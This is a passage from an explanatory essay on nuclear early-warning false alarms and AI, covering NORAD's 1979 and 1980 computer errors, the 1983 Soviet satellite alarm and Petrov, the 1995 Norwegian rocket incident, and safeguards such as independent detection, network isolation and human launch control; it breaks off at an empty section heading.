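# Faulty AI threat detection, defective autonomous weapons and the risk of war: the cases and the isolation measures

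## How a false alarm or a faulty weapon could start a war

States with nuclear weapons watch constantly for a nuclear attack, using early-warning systems made up of satellites, radars and computers that detect and report missile launches. A false alarm occurs when such a system reports an attack that is not happening. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to its forces. Errors can also occur at the weapon itself. A missile can fire by accident, or an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, can pick the wrong target. Either kind of error can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which people make a conflict more violent without intending to.

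Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence in parts of this machinery, mostly to sort sensor data and suggest actions. But the famous nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened without any AI in the modern sense. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) attributes several past nuclear false alarms to technical failures. These older cases are still some of the best evidence available, because an error takes much the same path through a warning system whether a broken part or a trained model produced it.

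### From the first sensor to the head of state

This section uses the American system as its example because it is the best documented. Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines nearer the coast in about half that time (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), a Russian missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, and an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume about one minute after launch. The satellite's data goes to a command centre, where computers generate an alert if the readings cross preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path.

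Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that an American alert requires at least two different and independent sensor systems to detect the threat, so a satellite report needs support from ground radars or aircraft. The alert then goes to centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officials review it. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, informs the President, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. An emergency conference then connects the President with the Defense Secretary and the country's top officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Congressional Research Service says these advisers tell the President what the system has detected and how they assess it. If the President orders a launch, the crews receive a coded message and verify it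 before they act. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, puts the launch sequence of the Minuteman II, a silo-based Cold War missile, at less than five minutes.

The first large American warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On a thirty-minute flight, radar confirmation would therefore come about halfway. A 1975 RAND report (released by the National Security Archive in 2019) estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. That leaves about eight minutes to check the warning and decide. The figures come from different decades and newer radars may do better, but the result agrees with the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which gives the President less than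 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive in about fifteen minutes. After subtracting the same seven minutes, about eight remain for detection, confirmation, the conference and the decision together.

The deadline exists because of a policy option, launch on warning: firing nuclear weapons after the system detects an attack and before the warheads land. Silos stand in fixed places that the other side knows, so a state that waits may lose the missiles in them. A Strategic Air Command history of 1968, in the National Security Archive release, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at those silos. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes the American version under the name "launch under attack", as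 the option to fire land-based missiles after Russia has launched and before its warheads destroy targets in the United States. (Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) keeps separate abbreviations for the two terms. Both concern the same half hour.)

The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that once the President has sent a launch order, nobody can cancel it if the alarm proves false. All the checking therefore has to happen before the decision, and the deadline is the same whether or not the missile is real.

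Critics and defenders of the policy disagree less about the minutes available than about whether the President must act within them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders answer those who see a high risk of miscalculation by noting that the United States has forces that would survive a first strike and that nothing requires the President to fire. They are right about the law and the forces, but this does not show what a President would do if the country's senior officers said that several hundred missiles would be lost in eight minutes. An internal critique from the Carter administration conceded that a President could decide in a few minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

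China is under this pressure too. Its military researchers fear that American AI will find and track Chinese missiles so well that the time for a nuclear decision shrinks from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. Beijing would then have to choose between launching on warning and risking its whole arsenal. The 90-second figure is a fear about future technology and nobody has measured it, but believing it gives a state a reason to shorten its own checks.

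### Rules, learned patterns and language models

The word "AI" covers several kinds of software in this debate, and they go wrong in different ways.

Rule-based automation, such as the threshold alerts described above, follows if/then instructions that people wrote. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that such a system applies the same rules every time, so its results are consistent and others can replicate them. That helps engineers find a fault afterwards but does not prevent it, and a bad rule will produce the same false alarm whenever the same conditions return. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which came out of a workshop with 30 specialists, reports that the United States uses this older kind of AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to combine data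 from multiple command centres for early warning.

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself using large amounts of example data until it can pick out patterns, such as the difference between a missile and other fast objects. The Federation of American Scientists workshop thought the United States was probably exploring such methods for nuclear forces, though the public record is thin. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Defense One (2025) reported that target warning in missile defence already had some AI elements. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to merge live video, satellite images, radar feeds and intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score attached. According to Military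 Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The request allows for an analyst to approve each alert, for a person only to supervise, or for the process to run automatically.

A learned system's weakness is its training data. Nuclear crises are rare and unlike one another, so they provide little data, and Messmer regards the gap between peacetime data and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to safe use. Developers have no record of real nuclear attacks on which to train a detector. They can use test launches, space launches and simulations, but these all differ from an attack in ways that may matter. It is also hard to explain afterwards why a neural network, the most common type of learned system, gave a particular answer, and an officer with only a few minutes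 cannot do so at all.

According to the Federation of American Scientists report, it is unclear from public reporting whether any state uses text-generating language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of advanced AI is already under way, and cite partnerships between AI companies and the American nuclear laboratories. However, those partnerships concern research and risk testing, not the operation of warning centres.

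The evidence is firmer outside nuclear command. Armed forces now build AI into decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions while a person decides. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes one that relies on software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the 2026 war with Iran, confirmed the use of several advanced AI tools. He said that they reduced hours or days of work to seconds and that people made the final decisions. An AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship has already caused a scare between nuclear powers, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*.

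AI could affect nuclear decisions even if no language model is ever used in a warning computer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI in intelligence analysis and targeting could shape how leaders interpret a warning and judge an adversary's intentions. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, which researchers call automation bias. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted studies in which people followed machine instructions despite obvious reasons not to.

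Messmer hopes AI will give leaders more time, since software can analyse sensor data faster than people can. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect faster escalation and leaders overwhelmed with information. The timings above suggest AI would save little time, at least in missile warning. Most of the half hour is spent waiting for the missile to come within radar range, assembling people and launching, so saving some seconds of processing would make little difference. If AI helps early warning, it will probably do so by reducing false tracks. The value of that depends on how much the false-alarm rate matters, which can be calculated.

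### Two routes to war

The simpler route to war starts with a false alarm. A sensor, a computer or an analyst mistakenly reports an attack, the report passes the checks, and a head of state orders a launch against an enemy that has not attacked. The enemy's warning system then correctly detects incoming missiles, and its leaders have good reason to fire back.

A response to a false alarm can fall well short of a launch and still do harm. A government that half believes an alarm may send bombers into the air or move missiles out of their garrisons. The other side, not knowing about the alarm, may detect the movement and take it for preparation for an attack. A false alarm can also concern missiles that have not yet been launched. American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for attempts to stop enemy missiles before they take off, by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. Under that doctrine,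 a wrong forecast could be enough to prompt an attack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that a forecasting product from the company Rhombus Power, which is said to track North Korean missile launches for a government client, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That figure does not separate events the software missed from events it predicted that never happened, and the second kind of error could prompt a mistaken first strike.

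A faulty weapon could also start a war if it fires by accident or selects the wrong target, and the affected state mistakes the error for an attack. Messmer calls a machine that fires on a target without human oversight a nightmare scenario, but considers fully autonomous lethal weapons a relatively remote possibility. A weapon that is not autonomous, such as an ordinary missile with a maintenance fault, could start a war in the same way.

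Better sensors help much less when a faulty weapon launches a missile by mistake, because the sensors have correctly detected a real missile. They can't show whether anyone meant to fire it. The state that made the mistake, whose own safeguards have already failed, has only minutes to persuade a frightened adversary that the launch was an accident. The adversary may also suspect the worst about that state's automated systems. The Federation of American Scientists workshop discussed the danger that governments will assume a rival has connected automated launches to its early-warning system, whether or not it has. Shared networks and bases for nuclear and conventional forces make a launch even harder to interpret.

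### What an alarm is worth

An official who hears an alarm needs the probability that it is real. That probability depends on the quality of the detector and also on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

The bar means "given", and P(alarm) is the probability of any alarm, true or false. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a very good detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

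Over 100 million such days, attacks would come on 100, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of some 10,099 alarms, or about 1%, would be real. Although the detector is excellent, its alarms would nearly always be wrong because attacks are so much rarer than faults.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis because an attack is more likely. If the chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000 per day and the detector stays the same, 100 million days of crisis would include 100,000 attacks, of which the detector would catch 99,000. It would also raise about 9,990 false alarms. About 91% of alarms would therefore be real, whereas before the crisis an alarm was almost certainly false.

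So officials are right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis. But under these assumptions one alarm in eleven is still false, and a leader who launches on every alarm will, in those cases, start a nuclear war without having been attacked. The 91% also depends on the true chance of attack, which nobody can measure. If that chance is one in 10,000 per day, an alarm is real about half the time; if it is one in 100,000, about 9% of the time. Governments estimate it from intelligence, their reading of the other side's leaders and their own fear. An intelligence error can therefore make a later sensor error far more dangerous, even if the two systems are unconnected.

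The false-alarm rate may also change in a crisis. Forces move, operators are tense, and both sides may interfere with each other's sensors. A learned system may receive data unlike anything in its training. If false alarms become ten times as common, occurring on one day in 1,000, the 91% falls to about 50%. People in the command centre would have no quick way of knowing that the rate had risen.

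The same calculation shows how software could help. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely changes the probability that an alarm is real. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that probability from 1% to 9% in peacetime and from 91% to 99% in a crisis. Programs that filter out false tracks could therefore make alarms more credible, provided that they do not also discard real missiles. However, the rare false alarms that remained would be even harder to disbelieve. A second detector that shared no faults with the first would help more. The contents of an alarm also matter. In 1983, a Soviet officer doubted an alarm partly because it showed only five missiles.

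### Detection, networks and the decision to launch

Proposals for keeping such errors from causing a war often treat three measures as one, under phrases such as "safeguards" or "keeping AI out of nuclear command", even though the measures act at different points.

*Independent detection* means confirming an attack with sensors that work on different physical principles and share no equipment, data path or software. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight that confuses the satellite should not confuse the radar. An alarm confirmed this way is more likely to be real. Two sensors that feed the same faulty computer are not independent, even if they work on different physical principles.

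*Network isolation* means giving nuclear command systems no data links to other networks, or only a few controlled ones. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop proposed air gapping, a strict form that removes all such links, so that AI agents cannot spread from one system into others. Isolation limits how far an error or an intruder can travel, but it cannot correct an error that begins inside the isolated system. For example, a faulty satellite in the nuclear network would still report a false attack over secure links.

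*Human control of launch* means that a person must act before anyone can use a nuclear weapon. Officials often call this having a "human in the loop". It guards against a machine turning a false alarm directly into a launch, and it gives someone a chance to doubt the alarm. But the rule does not require that person to have accurate information. It would be met even if a President with sole authority had eight minutes to decide and one wrong assessment on the screen.

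## The North American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and again in June 1980, computers at NORAD reported large Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. Officers rejected the reports within minutes because they could compare them with data straight from the sensors. Even so, fighters took off during the first alarm, and bomber crews started their engines during the later ones. The computers did not use machine learning. The sensors worked correctly each time, and the faults were in the equipment that processed and passed on their data.

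### Two routes for warning data

NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed what the sensors detected and sent the results to three other command posts. One was the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its reserve at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

*Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the 1980 alarms, describes a second route for warning data that bypassed NORAD's computers. The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. Other radars, including the northern ones that would track Soviet land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD. An officer at SAC could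 therefore check a report of submarine-launched missiles against direct data from both the satellites and Pave Paws, but a report of land-based missiles only against the satellite data.

When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts evaluated it in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference followed, which brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started measures to protect the forces. The last step, a missile attack conference, included the President.

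### Exercise data on live displays, November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at Fort Ritchie showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The fullest official account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, forwarded by a White House military aide (Odom 1979, in *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference.

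Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct feeds did not match NORAD's display. At about the same time, NORAD's own staff began to find inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found nothing, though both were working. Brown wrote that the conference conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two accounts may be measuring different intervals. Either way, the check took most or all of the eight minutes that would have been available in an attack by submarines near the coast.

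Ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on these alarms. So did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war, without the President or the Defense Secretary on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. PBS reports that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Both statements can be true, since a warning message does not order crews to a higher alert.

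Engineers were testing NORAD's main computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack somehow passed into the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

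Whatever the immediate cause, the test data could reach the live displays because testing and live warning shared a system. NORAD had foreseen this danger and recommended a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Before the reply was sent, American diplomats used the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) to brief the NATO allies. The telegram attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier, separate alert, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, later found that no such alert had occurred.

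### A failed chip, June 1980

The second fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed a false count of 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, is the main source for the minute-by-minute timeline of the longer alarm that followed on 3 June.

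At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards his display showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly already landed.

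NORAD's own screens showed no attack throughout, because data reached them by another path. Officers at the other posts could see on the same display boards that no satellite or radar had reported anything. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that the error was also apparent because the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts.

The Pentagon duty officer nevertheless raised the conference to a threat assessment. Hart and Goldwater say this was done to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference also triggered protective measures, and Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The presidential command aircraft near Washington taxied into position but did not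 take off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. On the afternoon of 6 June it succeeded, and SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Engineers had added a program to catch the error, but it did not stop the false data, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the presidential aircraft did not move this time.

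Investigators traced all three alarms to a multiplexer, the part of the communications equipment that put NORAD's results into message form. NORAD tested the lines by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the missile counts. A failing 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so that "000" could become "002" or "200".

A cheap chip could have this effect because the messages used to test the lines differed from warnings of nuclear attack only in their digits. NORAD also could not see what it was sending, and no program compared the outgoing messages with the data that had gone into them. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, attributes the June alarms to these missing software checks as well as to the chip. The chip was probably at fault, but Brown wrote to Carter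 in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

The twos may also settle the date of a well-known story. Robert Gates, a former White House official and later Defense Secretary, recounted that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches, a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the President. The hour fits 3 June 1980 much better than November 1979, when the alarm came later in the morning, and so does the count of 2,200. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Gates himself blamed exercise tapes, the cause of the November alarm, so he may have confused the two alarms.

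### The repairs

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that a repeat was now impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The rule still allowed the two to be connected. A separate test site in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million according to GAO, was the more thorough fix. Its computers were equivalent to those in the mountain but had no electrical connection to them. The site only began partial operation in September 1980, so in June NORAD had to search for the chip fault on the system it was also using to detect a real attack.

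NORAD also changed its messages so that line tests no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero. A new display let staff see everything that went out, and an alarm sounded whenever the system sent a real warning message. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, in which one program calculates a short code from a message's contents and a later program recalculates it. If the two codes differ, the message has changed on the way. The first calculation has to come before the equipment that might fail, because a code calculated afterwards would match the corrupted message. NORAD's new programs therefore traced each message throughout its preparation.

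SAC also changed its procedures. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bombers at any sign of an attack. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or until data arrived directly from the sensors. Waiting delays the bombers' response. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the engines early as prudent, because bombers on the ground have very few minutes to escape.

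In 1985, after these changes, GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that "the false events have not stopped". It also found that NORAD and the other command posts still processed data differently, so they could show different versions of the same event.

### How often warnings needed checking

Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980:

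| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences mostly concerned natural heat sources, harmless launches and changes to the sensors. Possible threats came up about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980. GAO lists five threat assessment conferences, including one on 6 June. The White House memo of that day and Brown's account both put that alarm at the lower level, so the correct number is probably four.

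Only two of the four false alarms came from faulty computers or data; the other two began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported that the radar made this identification "with high confidence" and that procedure called for a higher-level conference, which would have included Brzezinski and Brown. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the early path of one suggested that it could land in the United States.

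Nobody knows how common the computer errors were. NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980, but its staff estimated that a computer or communications device sent out false information two or three times a year. The hypothetical detector in the earlier calculation gave one false alarm in 27 years, whereas NORAD held four threat assessment conferences in nine months, none of them prompted by a real attack.

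### Normal accidents or working safeguards?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Systems are prone to this when they are complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too fast for anyone to stop and find out what went wrong. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts and connections.

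Sagan applied this theory to nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and much in the records supports him. The 427M system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and its engineers could not explain how the test data had escaped. SAC crews were heading to their aircraft before anyone knew what was wrong. A conference called to end a false alarm led to the launch of a command aircraft, and a test to find a fault caused another alarm. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with a tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. He also thinks that the same errors could have escalated much further if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

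The opposing view, which Sagan calls high reliability theory, is that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. Brown took roughly this position in 1979, when he wrote to Carter that "the systems worked as designed" and that several paths for warning data had given officers the basis for a correct decision. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded in 1980 that "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the bad data and prevented any irreversible step.

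After the June alarms, Brown wrote that they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and called the situation very serious, although he still trusted the people who checked the computers' output.

Brown and the senators have the better case about the alarms that happened. The checks caught the errors early, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. The record is much weaker evidence about the next alarm. A check that failed half the time would still have a one in sixteen chance of passing four tests in a row. All four threat assessment conferences also took place when the superpowers were not in direct confrontation. The faults were easy for these checks to catch because they did not affect the direct feeds. If the error had been in the satellites, as it was in the Soviet Union in 1983, the feeds would have supported the false alarm.

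The evidence that the military learned from the false alarms is mixed. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and SAC changed its rules within weeks. But the money for a separate test site, which would have prevented the accident, came only afterward. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the first alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

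Hart and Goldwater also doubted whether controllers who had recognised stray data on a quiet night could have handled a real attack that began with the same kind of confusion. An officer who has seen several false alarms may be slow to believe a true one, as Brown also warned Carter.

### What a learned detector would have changed

These alarms show that errors can enter a warning system before or after the part that analyses the data, though they are not direct evidence of how often machine learning would make mistakes. Replacing NORAD's analysis programs with a perfect trained model would not have stopped the June alarms, because the chip changed the messages after the analysis. A second model at SAC might have spotted that the numbers made no sense, but a simple error check would have done so at far lower cost.

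The exercise data would have been harder for a learned system to recognize as false. People had written the scenario to resemble a Soviet attack, and the staff at NORAD did not immediately realize it was an exercise. With no real attacks to learn from, a learned detector would have been trained largely on such scenarios. It would probably have reported the November data as an attack with high confidence, because it would have been trained to classify similar data that way.

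*'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) reports the hope that AI could separate false warnings from genuine ones. In 1979 and 1980 officers did this by noticing that the computer's report did not match the raw sensor data. They did not simply accept the report, which counts against the strongest claims about automation bias, but they had the raw data in front of them. Software that merges the feeds into one alert, as the Pentagon now wants, could make such a mismatch harder to see. Officers would then need a separate display of the raw sensor data that bypasses this software.

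## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. A Soviet satellite had picked up real light, which software misidentified as rocket exhaust. The error began at the sensor, unlike at NORAD, where the sensors had worked but the equipment behind them had failed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command of the bunker, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he was not sure.

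### How sunlight produced five launches

The satellite belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, used orbital mechanics and published data to work out how it detected missiles. American warning satellites look down on the whole face of the Earth, but an Oko satellite climbed to about 32,000 km over northern Europe and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the Earth's edge. Once a missile had risen a few miles, its exhaust would show against black space, with no bright clouds or snow behind it.

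The choice of infrared wavelength gave further protection. Forden and colleagues believe that the detectors used narrow bands in which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, the main products of burning rocket fuel, glow strongly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight in those bands, so sunlight reflected from clouds should have faded on its long, slanting path through the air. The air also hid a missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 km or 30 to 40 km, depending on the band. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to reduce false alarms.

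On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, and its line of sight through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, pointed straight at the sun. Forden and colleagues guess that there were clouds high above Malmstrom, with little air over them to absorb sunlight. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the equinox the angles allowed these to reflect it like mirrors. As one cloud after another caught the light, the system counted up to five launches. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reports a later explanation, compatible with the first, that the software could not properly handle reflected sunlight.

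Petrov recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer had rated the reliability of its alert as "highest" and that the signal had passed 28 or 29 separate checks. He did not say what each one tested, but many could have failed together if they relied on the same evidence. Suppose ten checks each stop nine out of ten false signals. If they are independent, one false signal in ten billion will pass them all. But if all ten examine the same spot of light for features of a missile plume, a reflection that passes one will probably pass the others too, and the figure could be closer to one in ten. The "highest" rating probably meant that the light closely matched the designers' description of a launch, and it did not measure how likely an American attack was.

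### What Petrov knew and reported

Petrov's job was to validate satellite warnings and pass them to the main early-warning centre. A check found the satellite in working order, so under the procedure he was supposed to report an attack, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018).

Over the years Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm, some better than others. The best known is that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive strike, so five launches were much more typical of a fault. But an attacker might fire a few missiles first, to blind the radars or kill the leadership.

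Petrov also told the BBC that another group of operators, who were watching the American missile fields, had registered nothing. They were probably looking at images from the satellite's smaller telescopes, which Podvig describes as an auxiliary channel in infrared and visible light. Their evidence was useful because it came from different instruments, though on the same satellite and at the same angle, but the protocol required him to go by the computer.

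Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) reports that Petrov also doubted the alarm because ground radar could not confirm a launch. But the radars could detect warheads only about 15 minutes before they arrived, so in the first minutes they would have shown an empty sky even in a real attack. Petrov was also suspicious that the signal had passed every check so easily, but a real missile should have passed them too. The system's newness gave him better grounds for distrust, and Podvig's figures support him. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days.

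Petrov said he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though in some retellings he kept the alarm to himself. He made the call two minutes after the alarm, according to an interview quoted in PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020). The computer may also have sent its warnings to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered the staff calling him for more information. He waited another 23 minutes before he felt sure nothing had happened.

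### How close was a launch?

Three weeks before the false alarm, a Soviet jet had shot down a civilian airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders were worried that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion. TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) assumes that if Petrov had confirmed the attack, the leadership would have fired back before the reported American missiles were due to land. The BBC also thought retaliation almost certain.

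An article from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, treats the night as routine. It says the main warning centre would have checked Petrov's report against other sensors before informing the supreme commander and the defence minister. Vasily Lata, a retired general, told its author that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system that controlled the forces. The article is openly hostile to Petrov's fame, and Lata's claim is hard to reconcile with Podvig's history, in which Oko went on combat duty in 1982. There is less doubt about the chain of command. The headquarters of the warning forces and of the air defence forces were above Petrov's centre, and the General Staff was above them.

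Soviet doctrine also made a launch less likely. Podvig concludes that the warning system's main task was to detect a large attack and that it did not have to detect isolated launches. Soviet planners had built their forces chiefly to survive a strike and retaliate afterwards. If they kept to that plan in 1983, a confirmed alarm would at most have led to a preliminary order to prepare the forces, and the Soviet Union would not have launched any missiles before warheads exploded on its soil.

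Petrov was therefore probably not the only safeguard against the alarm leading to war. But the higher headquarters were a weaker safeguard than their number suggests, because for about a quarter of an hour they would all have been judging the same satellite report, with no radar able to contradict it. A preliminary order could itself have frightened Washington. PBS raises the possibility that the Soviet Union would have launched by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent missiles instead of five.

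### A real rocket in 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists fired a Black Brant XII research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars correctly detected a rocket, but it was misidentified. Forden and colleagues explain that it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, to radars of limited resolution. Its burnt-out third stage followed it at about the same distance and speed as a Trident's discarded first stage. Its fourth stage reached a similar speed and height to a Trident's second stage, and it dropped its nose cone at a similar altitude.

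The missile crossed the path that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow, and nuclear explosions there could have blinded the radars to a larger strike. This made an attack conceivable, although a single missile flying away from Russia would be a strange way to begin one. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects him with his military advisers.

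The Oko satellites, which had caused the 1983 alarm, probably calmed the Russian leaders this time. By then they had continuous coverage of the American silos, and they showed no launches. They could not rule out Trident missiles fired from the Atlantic or the Pacific, which may be why commanders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. The launch notification sent beforehand had not prevented the alarm.

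A better program for reading the radar data might not have helped. If two rockets give the same radar returns, telling them apart requires other information. In 1983 a better program would have had more information to use, because it could have calculated the sun's position.

### Where a trained detector could fail

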